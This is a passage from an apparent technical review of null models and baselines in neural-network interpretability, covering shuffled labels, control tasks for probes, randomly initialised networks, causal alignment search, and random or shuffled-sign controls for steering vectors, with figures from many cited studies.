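Chance explains little of this drop. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million inputs is about 12,000 times the chance level (Koepke and colleagues give 800, which fits a collection of one million). The null hypothesis of no relation is therefore clearly false, but two models can exceed chance by this much and still disagree on more than 99% of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer structure. On this view, the local similarity that remained after calibration and the global similarity that did not are two measurements of the same coarse overlap.

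Some of the disagreement may come from the data rather than the models. A language model can't use a caption that names a car's make but not its pose to find other cars in the same pose, but richer captions did not close the gap. The trend with capability also levelled off for recent language models, and overlap fell when images had several valid captions.

### When shuffling is too weak a null

Shuffling the inputs removes every connection between two representations, including uninteresting ones. Two networks that process the same images will often represent the same pairs of images as similar simply because those images have similar pixels. In the earlier study of vision networks and word meaning, even comparisons with an untrained network scored higher than every shuffled comparison.

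Gröger and colleagues tested unrelated random networks on shared inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This result must depend on the inputs. If two random linear maps turn the same p isotropic input coordinates into d output coordinates each, their true CKA is about d/(p + d). It is near zero if p is much larger than d, but 0.84 for p = 768 and d = 4,096. In the second case, both maps preserve the distances between inputs quite well, so a shuffle test would correctly detect a relation that has nothing to do with learning.

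A high score doesn't show that two networks compute similar things either. In many networks, rescaling a hidden unit and undoing the change in the next step, as with the normalisation layers discussed earlier, changes the dot products between the inputs' representations but not the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that such changes allow a wider range of similarity scores as networks get wider. Networks with entirely different functions can approach the same highest score. That score is generally 1 when the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input coordinates, which is common with images. The proof concerns what is possible, and trained networks may be nowhere near these extremes.

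In Picozzi's study of whether language models share the directions that most affect their predictions, the choice of null model changes the conclusion almost completely. For a given context, Picozzi found the directions in each model's final activation space that change the next-word probabilities most. Moving along one of these directions raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others, and these changes form a vector with one entry per word. These vectors can be compared across models because the models share a vocabulary of common words. Picozzi took the top six from each model and measured how far the two sets span the same subspace.

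| Comparison for models from different families | Overlap of top six directions |
|---|---|
| Real models | 0.698 |
| Words shuffled | 0.025 |
| Size of each word's change kept, directions randomised | 0.636 |

In any context, only a few words are likely, and both models mostly agree on which. Almost any change in the activation shifts probability among those few words, so the vectors from both models have large entries in the same places. Shuffling the words destroys this agreement along with everything else, so the overlap looks very large by comparison. The second null model keeps the size of each word's change and randomises only its direction.

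If overlap is the average squared cosine between two subspaces, two random six-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 6/D. If all the changes fell on the same nine or ten words, D would be nine or ten and the overlap would be about 0.63 by chance, close to the value for the second null model.

The raw overlap exceeds that null by 0.063 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070), or about 9% of its value. The other 91% is a real similarity, since the models predict the same words, but it is no evidence that they share directions beyond that. The excess is larger between models of the same family (0.088) than between families (0.064), and sharing a tokenizer alone made no difference. It falls from 0.080 for the strongest few directions to 0.013 beyond the ninetieth, while the raw overlap stays nearly the same throughout.

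## Shuffled labels and randomised networks as controls for probes

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations and is right 97% of the time. The model may have worked out the sentence's grammar, or its activations may only encode which word is at each position, as even an untrained network's do. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that recognises the word and has memorised its tag can label it correctly even if the model hasn't worked out any grammar. A probe with enough parameters can memorise thousands of such pairs. Its accuracy therefore depends on what the model computed, what the input already contained and what the probe itself learned.

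### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, following the frequencies of the real tags, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Love" might be an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags, the results were:

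| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

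Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between trained and untrained networks. A linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. But on the random tags, the probe scored 65.2% on the trained layer and 75.7% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relies less on word identity and more on what the network learned. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the random task requires the exact word, while real tags often need only a cue such as the ending "-ing", which may survive in the trained layer.

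Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In the control for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, each word was randomly assigned one of three rules, which were to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The resulting selectivity of −0.7 may reflect that three simple rules are easier to learn than grammar, so it does not show that ELMo lacks syntactic information.

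Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the random tags are unlike language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, since the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on random tags depending on which representation it received. The control therefore measures the representation as well as the probe.

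Later methods penalise memorisation in the score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to learn or describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags scores badly even if it is accurate.

### Three controls and their questions

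Hewitt and Liang's random tags remain learnable on new sentences because the same words recur. If a researcher instead shuffles labels among individual examples, a probe learns nothing that carries over to new data. Such shuffles, and the randomisation of a network's weights, answer different questions:

| Control | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling and retraining | Shuffle all labels, then train and test a new probe | What does the whole procedure score when labels and activations are unrelated? |
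| Test-time permutation | Keep the trained probe and shuffle only the test labels | Could the test score be luck? |
| Randomised weights | Keep the labels, randomise the network and train a new probe | Does the score depend on what the network learned? |

Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of 1,000 new film reviews as positive or negative, with half of each kind. Permuting the test labels gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so luck cannot explain the result. Retraining on shuffled labels also gives about 50%, however large the probe is. The score is higher only if the procedure inflates it. For example, if the researcher tries 30 layers and reports the one with the best test score, shuffled labels would give about 53%, assuming the layers' errors are independent. Neither shuffle shows whether the model understands reviews. If a probe on a randomised network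 scores 70%, 20 of the original probe's 30 points above chance require no training of the network.

Shuffling labels only within groups can rule out the explanation that a probe merely detects which group an example belongs to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the correct answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recover position. The other shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position and retrains the probe. This shuffle preserves each position's success rate, so any advantage of the real probe must come from differences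 between states at the same position. All 50 main probes outscored their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions along which these averages varied most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

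They present the result as a counterpart to the dead salmon, but the comparison is inexact. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, but a random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so "excellent" and "awful" move the average in different directions. The probe found real information about the reviews, but it would be a mistake to credit that information to the network's training. The correlations may also be partly due to chance. The averages for 300 sentences have at most 299 principal components, and if all of them were tested at the 5% level, about 15 would pass by chance.

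Their remedy applies the permutation formula to random networks instead of shuffles. They reinitialise the network K times, repeat the whole analysis on each copy, and count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network. With K = 20, as in their experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The sentiment probes were linear and trained on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. To be significant at the 5% level, a layer had to beat all 20 random networks, so in every layer at least one of them did as well as the trained network. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than against guessing.

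Twenty random networks are too few for the test to produce very small p-values. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p-values below about 0.004, and therefore at least 239 random networks, so even the middle layers' result would not survive it. Méloux and colleagues write that full reinitialisation leaves no such artefacts, but the formula only limits the false positive rate to 5% *per test*. They also list random rotations of the activations as a possible null model, but this cannot work for ordinary linear probes, which perform equally well on rotated data.

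A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, used a more specific null that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later computation. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, and the trained model's final layers contained significantly more than the randomised ones. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The share of variance explained is said to "decrease" from 0.12 in the embeddings to 0.38 after the random layers, perhaps because a minus sign is missing.

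### An untrained network that reads

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* shows why shuffled labels cannot replace an untrained network as a control. In the study, vision models processed pictures of 1,561 written words and invented words, and even the comparisons with an untrained network scored higher than every shuffle of the labels.

An untrained network can't represent what words mean, but its representations do reflect how words are spelled. For words such as "torch", the ten nearest neighbours in an untrained network included a word that differs by one letter, such as "touch", in 33% of cases, compared with 0.6% by chance. Two networks that both place similarly spelled words near each other will therefore agree far more than expected from shuffled labels.

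The study therefore uses the untrained network's score as its baseline for evidence of meaning. That network placed a country's capital among its ten nearest neighbours in 1.7% of cases, while the large image model DINOv3-H did so in 60%. For nouns, the share of neighbours from the same category, such as animals or food, was 0.164 by chance and 0.183 in the untrained network. The trained model Web-DINO scored 0.187, which is above chance but too close to the untrained score to show that training taught it these categories. The baseline network is smaller than several of the trained models. It is also the only untrained network tested, so the comparison ignores variation between random initialisations. This variation matters for differences as small as 0.187 against 0.183, but hardly for 60% against 1.7%.

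### Causal alignment on random networks

A probe can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Causal alignment methods test whether the model uses it by changing the activations. They start from a proposed algorithm and look for a part of the network that behaves like one of its variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two-digit addition, with a variable that records whether the last digits add up to more than 9. It is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Copying the 0 into the first calculation should change the answer from 91 to 81.

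Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one input's activation to another's, and rotates the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Because training searches over rotations, this accuracy also needs a chance baseline. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* recounts that the method's inventors found accuracies near the chance level of 0.5 on small random networks, but up to 0.64 on very wide ones.

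Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map. They prove that such a map can align any network with any algorithm if, among other assumptions, no two inputs share an activation, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network solves the task. Under the first assumption, each activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and return an activation that produces it.

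The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" with the right name. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly from the start. With rotations, accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

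The non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed on names absent from training. This suggests that the maps had learned particular names rather than a variable for sentence structure, much as a large probe memorises tags. Sutter and colleagues draw the same parallel and note that the probing debate never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a philosophical answer by defining what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. Under this definition, the theorem rules out unlimited maps but not the method. According to the paper, there are no known examples of a pretrained language model storing a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store some that way. This supports using linear maps for now, but only weakly, because most searches so far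 have used linear methods. Ranking methods by accuracy alone, however, favours non-linear maps. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a non-linear method scored best in a competition to locate variables in networks, ahead of DAS, and the organisers warned that maps of this kind are highly expressive.

### When a random network is a poor null model

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tested ordinary DAS, with rotations, on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. DAS copied 256 of 768 rotated coordinates and reached an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95 in three runs on the trained network, but at most 0.39 on a random one. The paper counts this as a pass, but an accuracy so far below 0.5 is suspicious. The random network's F1 score on the task, a measure of classification quality, was 0.333, which is what a network gets by giving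 the same answer to every input when two answers are equally common. If the output barely responds to the activations, no rotation can control it, and even a far too flexible method would pass the test.

The article's results for partly randomised networks are more informative. When only the output layer and the two layers before it had random weights, the network's F1 was again 0.333, but DAS reached 0.70. The layer where DAS intervened still held what BERT had learned, and DAS apparently connected this information to the output, although the network itself no longer did.

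The article also reports an accuracy of 0.51 with shuffled target answers. As with probes, shuffled targets should give chance accuracy on new data for any method, so this result is weak evidence about flexibility. The training loss is better evidence. It stayed about nine times as high as with the correct targets, so the rotation could not memorise the shuffled ones.

A random network can also be too strict a baseline. Random layers often preserve the input well, while trained layers discard information that doesn't help with the training task. Word identity was easier to read from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network than from the trained second layer of ELMo. Sutter and colleagues found that the two smallest Pythia models were harder to align after training than before, and suspect strong anisotropy in the trained activations. A trained BERT may therefore have learned about sentiment even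 if probes on it do no better than probes on random copies, because individual words may be harder to read from its activations.

A probe's better performance on a trained network than on a random one is also ambiguous, because training changes almost everything at once, including the lengths of activations, their effective dimension and any rogue dimensions. More specific null models keep some of these changes. One, used in the geography experiment, randomises only the layers after the embeddings to test what those layers add. Another is the shuffled-text null from the study of word embeddings.

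### False variables in trained networks

Some false alignments depend on what a trained network has learned, so testing a random network will not reveal them. *Parasite Features* describes how DAS can join two unrelated directions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if an addition has a carry and −1 if not, and the network ignores this coordinate. The second coordinate controls the answer and is 0 for two inputs, one with a carry and one without. Copying the first coordinate from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) does not change the output. But if DAS copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the activation becomes (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1 instead of 0, so the answer changes as if the network used the carry.

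The paper produced such effects in trained language models with maps that were only slightly more general than rotations, because they also stretched or sheared two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, one map made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. In Llama-3.1-8B, another map appeared to find the carry, which rotations alone had not found. When the researchers removed the two dimensions this map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The model may use the dimensions a little, or compensate for their loss, but they do not appear essential to its addition.

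Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole activation instead of a learned part, as a reference that needs no training. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and leaves the second coordinate at 0. The diagonal part changed the second coordinate by −1, so the remaining, perpendicular part must change it by +1. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts on the output add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to respond linearly. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

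Distributed alignment search (DAS) often finds a part of the activation that has a larger effect than the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. Comparing a learned part with the whole activation exposes inflated effects, but a part whose effect is smaller than that of the whole activation can still combine unrelated directions. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it counts only whether the answer changed as predicted, not how strongly.

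## Random and shuffled-label controls for steering vectors

Almost any steering vector changes a model's output if the vector is long enough. Researchers often conclude that a vector represents a concept because it changes the model's behaviour as intended, but this conclusion depends on a comparison with vectors that do not represent the concept.

The most common steering vector is a difference in means. A researcher collects n pairs of texts, such as the same question with a flattering answer and with an honest one. If h(x) is the activation for text x at a chosen layer and position, then each pair gives a difference, and the steering vector is the average:

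dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), v = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.

The researcher then adds c·v to the model's activations, where the number c sets the strength.

### What each control equalises

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. But two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match vectors by their effect on unrelated text instead. They measure this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they shift. For weak steering along a vector v of length 1,

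KL ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv,

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the predictions respond to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times as large for the steering vector as for a random one, the random vector must be ten times as long to cause the same disruption. A control matched only by length would be far too weak in this case.

Other controls restrict the direction of the random vector:

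| Control | Keeps | Randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | Length | Direction |
| Random, same KL | Disruption of unrelated outputs | Direction |
| Random within the main subspace | The few directions along which activations vary most | Position among them |
| Covariance-matched | Average spread over all directions | Everything else |
| Shuffled signs | The text pairs, their activations and the averaging | Which text in each pair counts as positive |

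The last control multiplies each dᵢ by +1 or −1 at random before averaging, which is the same as swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Researchers can also match on length or KL when they use this control or either of the two above it.

### Realistic directions in GPT-2

Experiments on GPT-2 show how much the choice of random direction matters. Earlier work found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and researchers regarded this as a pathology of SAE errors. Daniel (2024) repeated the comparison with more realistic directions on about two million tokens.

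An earlier baseline, intended to be fairer, moved the original activation x towards a random activation r with the mean and covariance of real activations. But the direction r − x contains −x, so the movement also removes part of x. Daniel instead used the difference between two random activations. The means cancel, which leaves a covariance-matched vector with mean zero. This is also a suitable control for steering vectors, since they are differences between activations.

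Covariance-matched random directions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic ones did, and nearly as much as differences between two real activations. Compared with the covariance-matched directions, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological on average, although the result varied by layer. SAE feature directions all had larger effects than isotropic vectors, but some had smaller effects than the covariance-matched ones. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the isotropic baseline merely because activations vary a lot along it.

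### One steering vector and 960 alternatives

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. On 128 test items, the vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on a log-odds scale. They compared this effect with those of 320 random vectors from each of three families, all with a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. One family used the eight strongest principal directions of the activations.

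| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws at or above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Spread of cosines with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the cosines. In the first two comparisons, no draw was at or above the observed effect, so the permutation formula gives p = 1/321. Correcting for three comparisons triples this to 0.009. For shuffled signs, the formula gives 5/321, or 0.016. The steering vector therefore passed the first two comparisons and failed the third at the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01. It would have passed all three at the more common threshold of 0.05.

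The full criterion also required the seventh-worst of the 128 item effects to exceed the corresponding value for random vectors. The steering vector failed this requirement against all three families, but nobody knows how often an effective vector would pass.

The isotropic vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so averaging cancels any effect proportional to the vector. The remaining effect must come from disruption itself, which apparently makes this model look less sycophantic on this test.

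The effect rose quickly with similarity to the steering vector and then levelled off. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the full effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. Reversing the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90, so its direction matters. But the vectors in an isotropic control are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so outperforming them doesn't show that this exact direction is special. The percentages pool the three families and come from one behaviour in one layer of one model, so the effect may vary differently with similarity for other steering vectors.

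### Why shuffled signs preserve alignment

The average of many randomly signed differences is close to zero, but it remains aligned with the original vector no matter how many pairs there are.

Let u be the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along it. After the signs are random, the average has a component along u with mean zero and standard deviation rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of the whole average is about rms(‖d‖)/√n. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels:

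standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖).

Suppose every difference consists of 3 units along u and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. Each difference has length 5, so A = 0.6. With 100 pairs, the shuffled average typically has a component of about 0.3 along u, in either direction, and a perpendicular component of about 0.4. With 10,000 pairs, these components are about 0.03 and 0.04. In both cases, about 22% of shuffled vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector. More pairs make the shuffled vector shorter, but matching by length or KL scales it back up.

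For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577, and 25% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Luo and colleagues also simulated shuffles for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using only Qwen models. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.98.

Covariance-matched vectors can also resemble the steering vector. Their cosines with its direction u have a standard deviation of about √(uᵀΣu / tr(Σ)), where Σ is the activation covariance. This is the square root of the share of variance along u, so if u accounts for 10% of the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.32. Controls that match real activations more closely tend to be more similar to the steering vectors they are supposed to test.

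### What this means for the p-value

If the two texts in each pair are exchangeable, the p-value of 0.016 is valid however closely the shuffled vectors align with the steering vector, because the real signs are one of many equally likely arrangements. But the alignment limits what the test can detect. All four shuffled vectors that matched or beat the steering vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so its failure to beat them is not evidence that unrelated directions steer equally well.

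In the extreme case where all the differences are parallel, every shuffled vector is either v or −v after rescaling, so about half of them tie with the original and p is about 0.5, however well v steers. The test thus loses power as the pairs become more consistent, even though consistency is usually a good sign. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a quantity much like A, the mean cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, to predict how reliably a vector will steer.

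Comparing the lengths of the averages avoids this loss of power. In the example with 100 pairs, the real average is about 3 units long and the shuffled ones about 0.5. This comparison shows that the pairs share a direction, but not that the direction affects behaviour. Steering with the unscaled vectors would not show that either, because part of the real vector's larger effect would come from its greater length.

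Exchangeability is also doubtful here because, in the pairs behind the sycophancy vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Even if the model had no direction for sycophancy, the differences would share a yes–no component, so swapping the labels would change their distribution. A vector that passes the test may therefore represent "No" rather than resistance to sycophancy.

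To check that a vector can pass their full criterion, Luo and colleagues later tested one that moves a model from English to French, and it passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, these tests used balanced shuffles, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. Balanced signs cancel any component that is equally large in every pair, so the shuffled vectors in the example above would have no alignment with u. This makes it easier for the real vector to outscore the shuffled ones. It also weakens the p-value, which relies on the real score being equally likely to have any rank. That assumption does not strictly hold here, because the real arrangement has only positive signs and no balanced shuffle could produce it.

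### Steering that beats shuffled labels

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. The study steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. It fixed the layers and strengths on separate data, which gave 109 different interventions to test. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124. For each intervention, Raj drew 20 vectors from each of three control families:

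| Control | Average effect of control vectors | Interventions above the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Same KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |

Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions and writes that shuffling destroys "semantic alignment". By the derivation above, however, shuffling makes the alignment zero only on average. Half of the shuffled vectors point partly towards the steering vector and half partly away from it, so their effects average out but vary widely. This would explain why shuffled labels have almost no average effect but are still the hardest control to beat. In Llama 3.1, only 53% of interventions exceeded the 97.5th percentile for shuffled labels.

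The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, steering clearly outperforms generic disruption, and shuffled versions of the same vector come closest to matching it. Raj compares averages over many interventions, while Luo and colleagues test whether a single vector beats nearly all of its shuffles. Raj's 20 draws are too few for that test at a strict threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so Raj treats the percentages as descriptive.

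### One random vector is too few

Many studies use even fewer random vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events, such as changes in a relationship, and compared the results with a single random vector. At the second-highest strength, steering raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24.4 in the other. The random vector lowered it by 6.6 points at that strength and by 7.8 at the highest.

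With only one random vector, we can't tell whether any disruption makes stories less social or whether this vector just happened to. The steering results allow a rough check, because averaging the positive and negative effects cancels anything proportional to the vector. That average was −3.6 points at the second-highest strength and −3.3 at the highest, which suggests that disruption explains some of the random vector's effect, but perhaps not all of it. The steering effects are large enough that the main result probably holds either way, though the researchers call a single random direction a limited control.

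Random vectors can differ widely in their effects. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) steered a model with three vectors at once and measured how often each one made its characteristic words more likely. Across six tests, this happened for 58 to 88% of prompts, with a mean of 77%. Random vectors from three seeds averaged 48%, but ranged from 10 to 76%. The steering effect would therefore look very large or almost absent depending on which random result was used as the baseline. Two of the six real results, 58% and 70%, lie within the random range. Deng's p-values don't account for the variation between random vectors, because they treat the 50 prompts as the sample. As with the single random sign vector tested on 195 prompts, they measure how reliably one vector works across prompts, not how it compares with other vectors.

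The same problem affects controls that remove random parts of a network. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from Pythia 1B and reported a score of 36% for one seed, against 4% for the intact model. Eight further seeds averaged 8% and ranged from 0.7% to 28%, all below the original seed. In OLMo 1B, the original seed was typical.

The paper recommends at least five seeds if the random control has a large effect and considers one seed adequate if the effect is small. But a single seed can also show a small effect by chance. If the researchers had started with one of the seeds that had the smallest effects in Pythia, they would have seen no reason to try others.

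Random vectors can pass a test for coherent effects. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge texts that Gemma-3-4B wrote under steering. A vector passed if, in at least two of six groups of texts, the judge found its effect in at least 10 of 12 texts. Of the 50 random vectors per layer, 72% passed in the early layer, 60% in the middle layer and 40% in the late layer.

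The judge decided what the effect was after seeing the texts, like the annotators who found themes in random token lists. As in that case, the kind of effect was more informative than whether there was one. Most of the random vectors that passed had no distinct effect, and none made a fictional character talk like an AI assistant, though a few SAE features did.

### Better than random for the wrong reason

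Even many well-matched random vectors cannot show which property of the examples gives a steering vector its effect. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers always labelled A, B and C in that order. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. They subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length from the effects measured with the reassigned letters.

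With the original letters, steering towards the target answer raised its log-likelihood relative to the alternative by 4.63. When A, B and C stood for normal, expected and taboo, the original target letter still gained 3.07, while the answer with the intended meaning lost 0.97. In all five reassignments, the effect followed the letters more than the meanings. A random vector favours neither letters nor meanings, so the steering vector easily beats it in both cases. On another dataset of moral judgments, the effect followed the meanings more than the letters, so the problem does not affect every steering vector.

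Luo and colleagues used a similar check for sycophancy. Each fact appeared once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four cases. Steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four. In three, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the correct user by more than the researchers' tolerance. In those three cases, the vector seems to make the model oppose the user rather than follow the facts.

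### Testing the cosine of two extracted directions

Researchers often compare two extracted directions, such as a model's refusal directions before and after a change, instead of measuring behaviour. The cosine between them can be compared with two reference values. Unrelated directions usually give a cosine near 0, and two noisy estimates of the same direction usually give one below 1.

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) test against both controls in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They used English, Polish and French word vectors that earlier researchers had aligned so that translations lie close together. In each language, they fitted a direction that predicts people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant a word is.

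To test whether two directions are aligned at all, researchers can shuffle the ratings among the words in each language, refit both directions and recompute the cosine. Refitting makes the null directions reflect the uneven spread of the word vectors, which isotropic random directions ignore. If the two original directions share a set of neutral examples, the refitted directions must share one too, so that the null includes the similarity caused by the common baseline.

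To test whether the directions differ, they pool the words of both languages, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and fit one direction to each group. The cosines between the two directions from these random splits lie close to 1, and an observed cosine below nearly all of them indicates a real difference. This test assumes that words are exchangeable between languages. Since the word lists differ, a low p-value may reflect the choice of words rather than a cultural difference.

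Every pair of languages was significantly aligned (p < 0.001). For pleasantness, the 95% interval for the cosine was 0.87 to 0.89 between English and Polish, but 0.69 to 0.80 between English and French. This gap does not establish that French speakers differ more, because the French direction comes from only 993 words, compared with 3,584 for Polish and 13,541 for English. Fewer words give a noisier estimate, which lowers the cosine even if the true directions are identical. The intervals are centred on the observed cosine and do not correct for this.

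### The ceiling that noise imposes

The remedy suggested for the metacognition probes, computing each direction twice from separate halves of the data, shows how much noise lowers the cosine. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the expected cosine between the two copies of a difference in means. Suppose each class has n examples in d dimensions, with variance σ² in every coordinate, and the true class means are a distance δ apart. Each half has n/2 examples per class, so its estimate contains noise with a total variance of 4dσ²/n. The noise in the two halves is independent, so their dot product averages δ², while their squared lengths average δ² + 4dσ²/n. Therefore

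expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ² / (dσ²).

Varshney measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The ratio δ/σ ranged from 33 to 61 across layers, and the split-half cosines ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the values given by the formula. For a weaker concept with δ/σ = 5, the expected cosine would be only 0.51.

The ceiling is higher for the full data because each direction is computed from twice as many examples. If r is the split-half cosine, the corresponding value for the full data is R = 2r/(1 + r). Dividing the observed cosine between two directions by √(R₁R₂) estimates what it would be without noise. If both directions have r = 0.51, then R is about 0.68, and an observed cosine of 0.60 gives an estimate of about 0.89. The correction assumes independent errors, so it doesn't work for directions that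 share examples.

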